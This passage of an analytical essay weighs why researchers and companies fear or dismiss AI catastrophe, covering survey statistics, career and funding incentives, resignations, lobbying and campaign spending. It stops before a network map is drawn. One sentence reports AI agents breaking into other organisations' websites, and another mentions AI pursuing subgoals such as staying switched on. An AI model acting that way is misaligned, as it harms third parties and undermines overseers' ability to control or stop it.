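These averages depend on very few people. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample, and all their averages are multiples of one seventh (1.57 is 11 divided by 7), so there were probably seven of them. If one had answered 5 instead of 1 to the statement that the risks are overstated, the group's average would have risen from 1.57 to 2.14. The industry averages similarly suggest 14 people, too few to show that industry researchers in general are more dismissive than academics. A larger survey that Gates cites found industry researchers more worried than academics.

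The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is probably too wide to be chance, but selection could easily explain it. Most of the safety researchers came from one programme, the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which also funded the survey. People who apply for a fellowship in AI safety are likely to think already that AI is dangerous.

Field focuses mainly on what the participants knew. The least concerned were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts, and he suggests that some skepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. He writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. But in the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well, and 63% had either never heard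 of it or only heard of it. The other 37% knew at least a little about it, so the abstract's figure is too low.

The link between knowledge and concern is also weaker than the paper's conclusion implies. Field calls it strong, but he reports a correlation of −0.23 between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated, on a scale where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse relation. Differences in familiarity would account for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Other comparisons are more striking. For example, 15% of those who knew the concept of scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors) thought that people can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

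Familiarity with such terms may also reflect time spent on particular forums, as well as understanding. Another of the four concepts was "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Someone who knows that phrase has probably read the forums that Ahmed and colleagues studied. A researcher could understand the problem of controlling AI without knowing these terms.

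If unfamiliarity can explain dismissal of AI risk, it can also explain concern. Field found that the most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with machine learning concepts. A skeptic might say that they fear AI because they don't know how it works, though Field does not draw that conclusion. The evidence for each explanation is a modest correlation.

### Which came first?

Researchers may dismiss AI risk because they know little about it, or they may know little about it because they think the subject is silly and see no reason to read about it. Few astronomers know much about horoscopes, for example, but nobody thinks this is why they reject astrology. A survey that questions people only once cannot show which explanation is correct.

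Field's reading experiment could have helped show whether unfamiliarity causes dismissal, because Field assigned the texts at random. If it does, people who read a good introduction should become more concerned than people who read something else. The texts were by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and, for comparison, a *Wired* journalist who did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance.

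That result counts only a little against the idea that ignorance causes dismissal. The reading took less than five minutes, and Joy's essay is mainly about other technologies. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It also could not show whether people who already dismiss the danger avoid reading about it. Field thinks the small effect is evidence of robust worldviews, but five minutes of reading seldom changes anyone's mind on any subject.

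Researchers could learn more by following the same people for several years, starting before they choose a specialty. They would ask graduate students about their beliefs and knowledge each year and record which groups they joined or left. The competing explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | What the yearly answers would show |
|---|---|
| Selection | Students who later join a safety group are already more concerned than their classmates |
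| Socialization | Students who join start out like their classmates and become more concerned afterwards |
| Ignorance causes dismissal | Students who learn the concepts become more concerned afterwards |
| Dismissal causes ignorance | Students who dismiss the danger early learn fewer of the concepts later |

The same survey could test skeptics by checking whether students who join a conventional machine learning laboratory were already calm about AI risk or became calm there. It would also help researchers separate the causes of a gap like the one Field found, where safety researchers and academics were 1.7 points apart on whether the risks are overstated. If, hypothetically, the two groups had been 0.8 points apart before they entered their fields, selection would account for 0.8 of the gap, and whatever happened afterwards would account for the other 0.9. The researchers would have to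 keep questioning people who left, because a group can also come to agree when its dissenters leave.

The same problem arises inside the AI industry. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The companies may hire people who expect fast progress, or their employees may pick up that expectation from one another. Their pay may also influence their views. But employees also see new systems before anyone else, and if that is why they expect fast progress, their expectation is based on evidence.

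Even a survey over many years could not fully separate evidence from social pressure, because a good course in AI safety gives students both arguments and friends. Participants would have to be chosen at random, which a training programme for safety researchers could do by lottery if it had more qualified applicants than places. It could later compare those who got in with those who did not. A second lottery could send some students to an equally good course taught by researchers who are skeptical of AI risk. If most students in each course came to agree with their teachers, neither group's agreement would be much evidence about AI.

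## Careers, salaries and company interests

Most people who study or build AI do it for a living, and their beliefs about its dangers may depend partly on who pays them and for what. *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018), by Seth Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, gave the first sustained account of how doubts about AI risk could serve the interests of the people who voice them. Baum took no side on whether those doubts are correct.

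### Baum's two kinds of politicized skepticism

Baum distinguished intellectual skepticism, which aims to understand a subject better, from politicized skepticism, which people voice in public to achieve some other goal. The same statement can have both aims.

Baum's main model of politicized skepticism is the "tobacco strategy". When scientists linked smoking to cancer in the 1950s, cigarette companies could make regulation look premature by persuading officials and the public that the science was unsettled, without having to prove that smoking was safe. Other industries later did the same with acid rain, global warming and toxic chemicals. Baum thought AI companies could have the same motive if superintelligence promised large profits and governments wanted to restrict it.

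The other kind of skepticism protects a field's reputation and funding. An academic who remembers earlier collapses in AI funding might play down superintelligence so that nobody blames ordinary AI research when grand predictions fail. Baum saw a parallel in nanotechnology, where predictions of molecular machines overshadowed more modest work.

Politicized skepticism concerns what people say, which may differ from what they believe. Baum gives the example of ExxonMobil, whose scientists confirmed climate change while its publicity cast doubt on it. Such skepticism explains what people believe only if they come to believe what it is in their interest to say.

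In 2018 Baum found only hints of either kind. Eric Schmidt and Mark Zuckerberg had dismissed the danger while running large technology companies, but Baum admitted it was perhaps just conjecture that Zuckerberg did so to protect Facebook. Only two of 45 projects to build artificial general intelligence dismissed the risks. Skeptics ran no advertising campaigns and seldom attacked their opponents. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni quoted a comparison of Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he apologized for it.

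The tone has changed since then. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, blames calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). Baum expected corporate skepticism to grow once profits were at stake, and they now are. Anthropic was expected to be worth more than $1 trillion when it listed on the stock market, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

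But the companies that build the most advanced models have mostly not followed the tobacco strategy. Anthropic and OpenAI have warned that their own products could endanger humanity, while Jensen Huang, whose company sells them chips, complains of excessive alarm. Baum had also suggested that companies might voice concern to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their care for the environment.

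Academics' wish to protect AI research funding should be a weaker cause of skepticism now. Baum thought this motive was already weaker in the boom of 2018, when AI researchers could easily find work. If academics are still skeptical in today's much larger boom, fear for their budgets is a poor explanation, unless they expect the money to disappear again.

### Pay, grants and publications

The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who took jobs in industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson published these figures in *Science* in 2023, in the article behind MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*. The trend may have reversed. Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a summary of an annual survey of the field, reports that the number of new PhDs rose 22% between 2022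 and 2024 and that the new graduates took jobs in academia.

A salary gives people a reason to want their employer to prosper, and shares give them a stronger one, but neither clearly makes them calm about AI. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI could kill humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. He said this while the company was preparing to sell shares. In the larger survey that Gates cited, industry researchers were more worried than academics, which also counts against a simple link between company pay and calm.

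Companies can influence academics without employing them. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared technology companies with tobacco companies, which had secretly recruited sympathetic scientists in a scheme called Project Whitecoat. They looked into 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley and found enough funding information for 149. Of those, 77 (52%) had received a grant or award from a large technology company. If none of the other 118 had received one, the share of all 267 would be 29%.

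Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI, a field that is supposed to hold companies to account, 58% of those with known funding had received company money directly. The share among all professors working on AI was also 58%.

More recent counts use narrower measures. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, examined nearly 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences and counted a paper as industry-funded only if it acknowledged company funding. By this measure, industry funded less than 2% of papers in 2015, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Public bodies and non-profits funded 51% between 2018 and 2022.

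| What counts as a tie to industry | Among whom | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company grant or award at any time | Professors at four universities | 52% | Abdalla and Abdalla |
| A grant, a company-funded education or a past company job | The same professors | 84% | Abdalla and Abdalla |
| The same broad tie | Those who had published on AI ethics | 97% | Abdalla and Abdalla |
| A company co-author | Papers at leading conferences, 2020 | 38% | MIT IDE |
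| Company funding that the authors acknowledge | Papers at ten leading conferences, 2022 | 9% | Gnewuch and Ruas |

Critics who say industry has bought the field can therefore cite the 97% figure, and its defenders can cite the 9% figure. Acknowledgements probably undercount industry ties. In a neighbouring field, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that 49% of prominent papers had industry ties the authors could have disclosed, but that readers could identify ties from only 20% of the papers.

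Money can affect what people study without changing what they conclude. The research council that the tobacco companies created paid for much sound science, but mostly on subjects other than the effects of smoking. A professor with a company grant to improve image recognition has no need to deny that AI could be catastrophic, because the question may never come up. Funding could therefore explain why some researchers take little interest in the danger better than it explains why others confidently dismiss it.

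Publication rewards may work the same way. Gnewuch and Ruas found that 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. Company funding may bring papers more attention, or companies may choose to fund researchers who would have been widely cited anyway. Academics also need companies to give them access to AI systems. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), industry produces over 90% of notable AI models, and the developers of the most capable models increasingly keep their training methods private.

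Abdalla and Abdalla did not accuse the companies of intending to distort research. They pointed out that the tobacco companies' intentions became known only because lawsuits exposed their documents. They also did not ask the professors about catastrophe. A good test would be to ask the 77 professors with company grants and the 72 without them how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. The direction of the effect would be hard to predict, because the funders included both OpenAI and Nvidia.

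### Bengio on looking the other way

People can also have an interest in thinking well of their own work. In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio describes how this affected him. He began his research in 1986 and for most of his career regarded it as pure science. Around 2019 he read a draft of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, which warns that people could lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. He understood the argument but continued to feel good about his work, "somehow looking the other way".

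He had reasons for staying calm. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening. When ChatGPT appeared, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was impressed, and by the summer of 2023 he was 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

Bengio thinks the change was hard because it meant questioning the value of his work and of himself. He writes that most people want to believe they are doing good, so they brush such thoughts aside or look for reassuring arguments. He told TIME (*Yoshua Bengio*) that it was like behaving well all your life and then learning that you had been building a bomb.

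This explanation passes the first two of the four tests, since Bengio says he felt the discomfort, and it favours dismissing the risk. It does less well on the other two. Hinton and LeCun had invested as much of their lives in the same research, but only LeCun remained calm. Bengio also changed his mind when the systems improved, so the discomfort may have delayed his response to the evidence but did not prevent it.

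His essay is also a recollection, and someone who has changed sides may remember an ordinary mistake as evasion. Many people with no career to protect also thought the danger was remote, given what AI systems could do in 2019.

The same discomfort could now bias Bengio in the other direction, because he has warned the public about a catastrophe and would find it painful to discover that he had frightened people for nothing. He says that biases probably still affect his thinking, and he asks people with strong opinions on both sides, including himself, to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

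### Interests that favour concern

AI safety researchers' jobs depend on AI posing a risk. If AI turned out to be easy to control, donors would have less reason to fund institutes, fellowships and conferences on controlling it. Some people who warned about AI before it was fashionable now advise governments and appear in the news, and they would lose standing if the danger proved imaginary.

Firms that test AI models have a similar interest. Amodei has proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and he named METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, as one that could do it. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, another evaluator, told the Associated Press that many evaluators are interested in the greater access, though he doubted whether they could keep their independence. Ng's complaint about firms that profit by helping others comply with rules would apply to evaluators.

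Career interest favours a particular kind of concern, however. A safety researcher who wants grants to continue has a motive to think that the danger is serious and that research can reduce it. Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom is less convenient, because it implies that people should stop building advanced AI, and perhaps that most safety research is futile. A researcher at an AI company also has an interest in believing that their work is worth doing, and so has a motive to think that any danger is small enough for it to continue.

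Liron Shapira accuses Anthropic of exploiting this middle position. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Shapira accepts that Anthropic's employees are genuinely afraid but thinks the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem it can handle. He calls this "tractability washing" because he thinks that when a careful company builds AI, it looks acceptable for anyone to build it.

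Most people at such a company do not work on safety. According to Wang and Soni, Anthropic said about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety. It also told investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear.

### Profit as an explanation of both beliefs

Emily Bender, a computational linguist, argued in The Atlantic's *AI Doomerism Is a Decoy* (2023) that talk of extinction advertises the product. The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* gives an earlier example from 2019, when OpenAI withheld its model GPT-2 as too dangerous, then released it with no result except greater curiosity about the company. The article concedes that the evidence for Anthropic's later warning about its Mythos model, which found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems, was unsettling.

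Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI executives have reversed the tobacco industry's strategy. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to call for more research instead of directly disputing findings that smoking was harmful. Kayser-Bril thinks AI executives emphasize speculative future dangers to make documented harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and to make themselves seem the only people able to control the technology. He says a secret agreement is unlikely and that they more probably noticed how well the story worked.

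The Atlantic had compared the same warnings to the public relations of tobacco and oil companies, which also claimed to have asked for regulation. So writers have used cigarette companies to explain doubt about AI risk, to explain alarm about it, and as a contrast to that alarm. Each comparison may fit some company. But if some companies deny the danger for profit and others stress it for profit, knowing that a company wants profit does not help predict what it will say.

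An explanation based on company interests can be informative if it specifies which company and which rule. A developer that sells access to closed models gains from different rules than a company that publishes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, or a company that makes chips. The table shows what each would favour if it cared only about profit.

| Proposed rule | Closed-model developer | Open-weight developer | Chipmaker |
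|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip sales to China | Favours: they slow foreign rivals | Favours, if its rivals are Chinese | Opposes: it loses customers |
| Restrictions on releasing models openly | Favours: they remove cheap competition | Opposes | Opposes: fewer firms would need chips |
| Government tests before release | Favours only if rivals suffer more from the delay | Opposes | Opposes if sales slow |
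| A permanent ban on superintelligence | Opposes | Opposes | Opposes |

Some of the evidence fits these predictions. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, a hostile article from Blaze Media, notes that Amodei has lobbied for limits on chip exports and that open-weight models threaten Anthropic's business. Huang's calm fits too. But a person sincerely afraid of AI would also want to keep advanced chips and dangerous models out of reckless hands, so we cannot tell from these cases whether the motive is fear or greed. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, the coalitions of Baptists and Bootleggers that Andreessen described can produce the same rules as direct lobbying by the industry. The rules are therefore weak evidence of their supporters' motives.

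Cases in which fear of AI and the pursuit of profit would lead to different actions are more informative. Profit would not easily explain an AI developer's support for a rule that cost it more than its rivals, or a chipmaker's request for limits on its own sales. OpenAI accepted a cost of this kind when it paused training of its most advanced models, but its agents had already broken into other organisations' websites, and the company may have wanted to avoid something worse. Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier.

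In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it used fear to get rules that would serve the company instead of the public. By August 2026 he was attacking a proposal for a body that would test and approve models before release. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him calling it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences.

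But a queue also delays Anthropic. The plan would help the company only if smaller rivals also had to wait or could not afford the tests, so whether the charge holds depends on which models the rule covers. Stosz, who used to lead the government agency that tests AI models, offers better evidence of self-interest. He said the companies are not asking for more oversight from that agency and want to choose their own evaluators.

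An accusation of regulatory capture can also serve the accuser's interests. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, uses that phrase for companies that complain of capture in order to defeat regulation. Sacks invests in technology companies, so he can be suspected of self-interest just as Amodei can.

Kayser-Bril observes that official documents on AI risk from 2016 and 2021 did not mention the collapse of society, but that by September 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, the President of the European Commission was speaking of extinction. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out in the meantime, and they had alarmed Bengio, who had no AI company to protect from the Act.

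The executives' own fears predate their companies. Alexander points out that Amodei was debating the danger with Yudkowsky in 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, and Sam Altman said something similar in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI. Their companies therefore probably did not cause the belief, though profit could still affect when and how loudly they express it.

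Alexander does not apply the same check to both sides. While arguing that money does not explain the fear of AI, he remarks that LeCun "runs a $3 billion AI company, and says he isn't worried". LeCun was already saying this in 2023, when he worked for Meta, so the new company cannot be the cause of his view. To attribute it to his job at Meta instead, one would have to know what he thought before he joined.

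If fear sells AI, we would expect companies to emphasize AI's dangers most when selling their shares. Anthropic's public filing for its stock market listing in October 2026 devoted 93 of 335 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company, devoted 38 pages to risks in a filing of more than 250. Wang and Soni, who reported on an earlier draft of Anthropic's filing, wrote that few if any companies have warned investors that their product might cause human extinction.

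Page counts are weak evidence, though, because companies must disclose risks when they sell shares, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* explains. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who shares the fear of AI, complained after a close reading that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. That counts against the theory that Anthropic frightens people to attract investors. It is consistent with the theory that the company frightens legislators to obtain favourable rules, and with the possibility that the company is sincere and its lawyers wrote the filing.

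### People who speak against their interest

An employee's concern about AI is harder to explain by financial interest when the employee gives up money to warn about it. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. According to Alexander, this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Kokotajlo now puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, probably gave up more. Hinton left Google in 2023 before he began to warn the public full-time.

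These actions are good evidence of sincerity. Albergotti, a technology journalist, thought Anthropic's leaders were sincere too, but he based that on his experience of judging corporate claims, while Kokotajlo's refusal had a price. However, a sincere belief can still be wrong, and someone may give up a fortune for a belief they acquired from friends. The sacrifice does not make the belief any more sensitive to evidence.

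Leaving can also bring rewards. Kokotajlo now leads an advocacy organisation, and people who resign with a warning receive attention they would not have had as employees. The lost shares may matter less to someone who is already rich or who values the respect of others worried about AI. An employee who expected AI to end the world within a few years would also have less use for the money.

Several people who resign may not have reached their views independently. For example, Kokotajlo told the Associated Press that he had counselled Coxon before Coxon resigned.

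People who resign are also a self-selected group. Alexander says there are dozens of people like Kokotajlo and Coxon, but he does not say how many employees left the same companies during those years for a better salary or because they were tired of the talk of doom. A researcher who leaves Anthropic because he has stopped worrying is unlikely to make the news.

Skeptics less often speak against their own interests, partly because fewer of them stand to gain from concern about AI risk. Gebru's break with Google makes her more credible about the harms of language models, but not about the chance of extinction. The nearest equivalent to Kokotajlo would be a safety researcher who gave up a grant or a post after concluding that the danger was overstated. Funders and institutes could look for such people by asking everyone who leaves the field why they left, and AI companies could ask their departing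 staff the same question.

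## Investigations of who funds whom

Since 2023, reporters and activists have used records of grants and campaign donations to show who pays the people who warn about AI and the people who resist restrictions on it. Most investigated only one side. They usually proved that somebody received money, but seldom asked whether the recipient would have believed something else without it.

### Politico and the fellows in Washington

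In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Politico found that Open Philanthropy had in effect created the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service in 2022. Horizon was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The Senate majority leader's three main allies on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow who worked on AI or biosecurity.

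Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows, but it gave much more to research organisations. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) received $97 million in two grants. The RAND Corporation, a think tank, received $15.5 million in the spring of 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. The Center for AI Safety received $5.2 million some months before it organised a public letter about the "risk of extinction from AI".

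Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that the focus on existential dangers would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would help bring in licences for advanced AI, which would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competition. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

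Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that such rules would burden the largest companies most, and that neither its funders nor its grantees were after money. Moskovitz pledged to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the fellowship did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. RAND and CSET said their donors did not influence their conclusions, which an organisation would say whether or not it was true. But Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners", so the experts who favoured it were not simply promoting Anthropic's position.

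Politico's best evidence of influence was an email that Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, sent in April 2023. He attached a proposal for licensing AI, said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the proposal was not yet final. The email shows someone at a funded organisation trying to persuade Congress, but it does not show why he held his views. Politico described Alstott as a well-known effective altruist, and RAND received its AI grant the same month, so the grant was probably not the source of his views. The people he emailed belonged to the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations that another billionaire, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, established.

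Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on lobbying the federal government in 2022, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). That is about 23 times what Open Philanthropy set aside for the first fellows. But the ratio exaggerates the difference, because the companies lobbied on everything from taxes to privacy, and Open Philanthropy's grants to think tanks were much larger than its spending on fellows.

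### How the totals grew

In November 2025, David Sacks argued on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. Fortune (2025) reported that he relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology and culture. She had documented hundreds of groups that want strict regulation or a moratorium, and had traced much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried, and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. She said the donors had together given more than $1 billion. Open Philanthropy disputed the accusation, and the blogger Matthew Adelstein objected that her map joined together hundreds of separate organisations.

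Weiss-Blatt's total depends heavily on what she includes. In December 2023 she put it at half a billion dollars since 2014, or about $50 million a year. According to Techdirt's *2023*, she used effective altruist organisations' websites and public donation databases, and left out spending on present concerns such as privacy and fairness. Another summary of public data gave $883 million. In a later post, preserved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, she wrote that both sums left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Including it raised the totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

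Buterin gave the institute that $665 million in cryptocurrency in 2021. The gift makes up more than half of the $1.1 billion, but it is money one organisation received, not money the movement spent. Most of the rest is grants. Press.lv's *Кто платит за ИИ-панику в мире*, a Russian-language article from November 2025, attributes about $780 million to Open Philanthropy and $117 million to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn supports.

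By October 2026 Weiss-Blatt had reached a total of nearly $3 billion by adding past grants, capital that donors had transferred, and projections of future giving. A past grant has probably paid somebody's salary, but transferred capital can sit in an account for years, and a projection may not come true. For example, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's next wave of grants depends on two AI companies' stock market listings. People who worry about AI may therefore soon be paid with money that AI companies made.

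Others have published much larger totals. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post story about a report in which the Bull Moose Project claims that donors around Coefficient Giving have spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion. These figures probably include a good deal of giving unrelated to AI, since Coefficient Giving also funds global health and animal welfare.

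The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* reports that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which receives some of Moskovitz's money, pays reporters an average of more than $7,600 for each article it supports. The Dossier thinks this buys fearful coverage, but does not compare these articles with others on the same subjects. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) looked into influencers and AI safety messaging, and noted that Moskovitz and Tallinn had also invested early in Anthropic.

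### DataRepublican and the replies of effective altruists

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 prompted another investigation. After his post about the dangers of AI reached a huge audience, commentators on the right suspected an organised campaign and began tracing the finances of groups such as METR. A conservative data analyst known as DataRepublican announced a map of the whole effective altruism network.

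In an essay published the day before its release, she explained why the subject mattered to her. She repeated the objection that, by longtermist arithmetic, any chance of extinction above zero justifies acting. She added that effective altruists would be just as frightened if nobody had invented AI.

She offered no support for this claim that their fear does not depend on the evidence. Bengio and others became alarmed only after AI systems improved. She also writes openly that Christians should "entrust the future to God", a trust in providence that may favour calm.

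Effective altruists answered the criticism in November 2026. *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP article in Khaleej Times, reports that a White House memo had accused them of preferring to save "shrimp over families". Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said global health and development had received much more money than AI for many years. Shanil Wijesinghe, who works for a Canadian nonprofit, said the movement's members share values but interpret them differently. Sjir Hoeijmakers of the charity platform Giving What We Can thought it was good that the movement has no leader, even if its story sometimes goes untold.

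Robinson's point matters for the totals, because anyone who counts all of the movement's money as AI money includes spending on malaria programmes. But it doesn't apply to Weiss-Blatt's 2023 figure, which covered only AI risk.

### The industry's political money

The largest campaign organisation on the industry optimists' side is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs started in August 2025. Super PACs are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) explains that the network wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its largest donors.

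Leading the Future said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Its main committee's filing with the Federal Election Commission showed $50.3 million raised directly. Part of the difference may come from its affiliates, which include Build American AI, a nonprofit that can run issue ads without disclosing its donors. The network also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). A watchdog alleges that this breaks disclosure rules, and Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment. Counts of congressional spending leave out Meta's own committees, which focus mainly on state elections.

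The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's associated nonprofit, Public First Action. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the donation on elections. The $20 million is therefore money for influencing policy and should not be counted as campaign spending.

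Brockman's donations show why investigators should distinguish pledges from payments. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that he had planned to give Leading the Future another $25 million but backed out after OpenAI employees protested. Ron Conway, the only Democratic funder the network had named, said he would not give again.

Reported figures differ even for money already spent. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, put Leading the Future's spending at $28.4 million in mid-October. NDTV Profit put it at at least $54 million after the election. Late spending cannot explain the gap, because the network spent only about $10 million on the whole general election. The lower figure may cover only spending for or against candidates. Adding up figures from different articles is risky because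 they may count different kinds of spending.

| Who | Raised or received | Pledged or planned | Spent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $125 million in late 2025, by its own account | $140 million "committed" | At least $54 million | HR NEWS; NDTV Profit |
| Public First | — | — | Over $63 million, by its own account | NDTV Profit |
| Public First Action | $20 million from Anthropic | — | None of that gift may go to elections | Sledge |
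| Guardrails Alliance, a pro-safety super PAC | $1.65 million in new donations | — | $1.2 million by mid-October | Hashim and Irwin |
| Tomorrow Together, another pro-safety super PAC | — | $4 million | — | Hashim and Irwin |
| Five technology companies | — | — | Nearly $69 million on lobbying in 2022 | Lazzaro |
| Open Philanthropy | — | — | About $780 million in grants on AI risk by 2025 | Press.lv |
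| Future of Life Institute | $665 million | — | — | *Test Information Space* |
| Donors around Coefficient Giving, as the Bull Moose Project counts them | — | $37.8 billion | $5.9 billion | Pixel Envy |

A dash means the source gives no figure. The rows cover different periods and purposes, so column totals would not be meaningful. For example, Open Philanthropy's grants paid for a decade of research as well as advocacy, while Leading the Future exists to influence politicians.

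The two sides spent about equally on campaigns, but the totals are very different if one counts everything that rich technologists gave to politics. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million in the election cycle, mainly to Republicans. Less than half of it went to Leading the Future. A critic of the industry could count the whole sum as AI money, though much of it may have had other purposes, just as a critic of effective altruism can count its giving to global health.

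### What the money bought in the midterms

The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District in June 2026. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, who helped write the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

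Of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 (85%) won in November, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit published its tally. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates (59%) won. But Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats, where its candidates would probably have won anyway. In its biggest gamble on a competitive race, two linked committees spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost. Democrats also did well generally, which makes it harder to credit or blame either network for a result.

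Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate and said that anyone serious about passing it should build a broad coalition. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### How to read a network map

A network map consists of nodes, which stand for people or organisations, and edges, the lines that join them. Each edge means that its maker found some connection between two nodes. DataRepublican's project belongs to this genre, and the connections in the Politico article are enough to draw a small map and see how it works:

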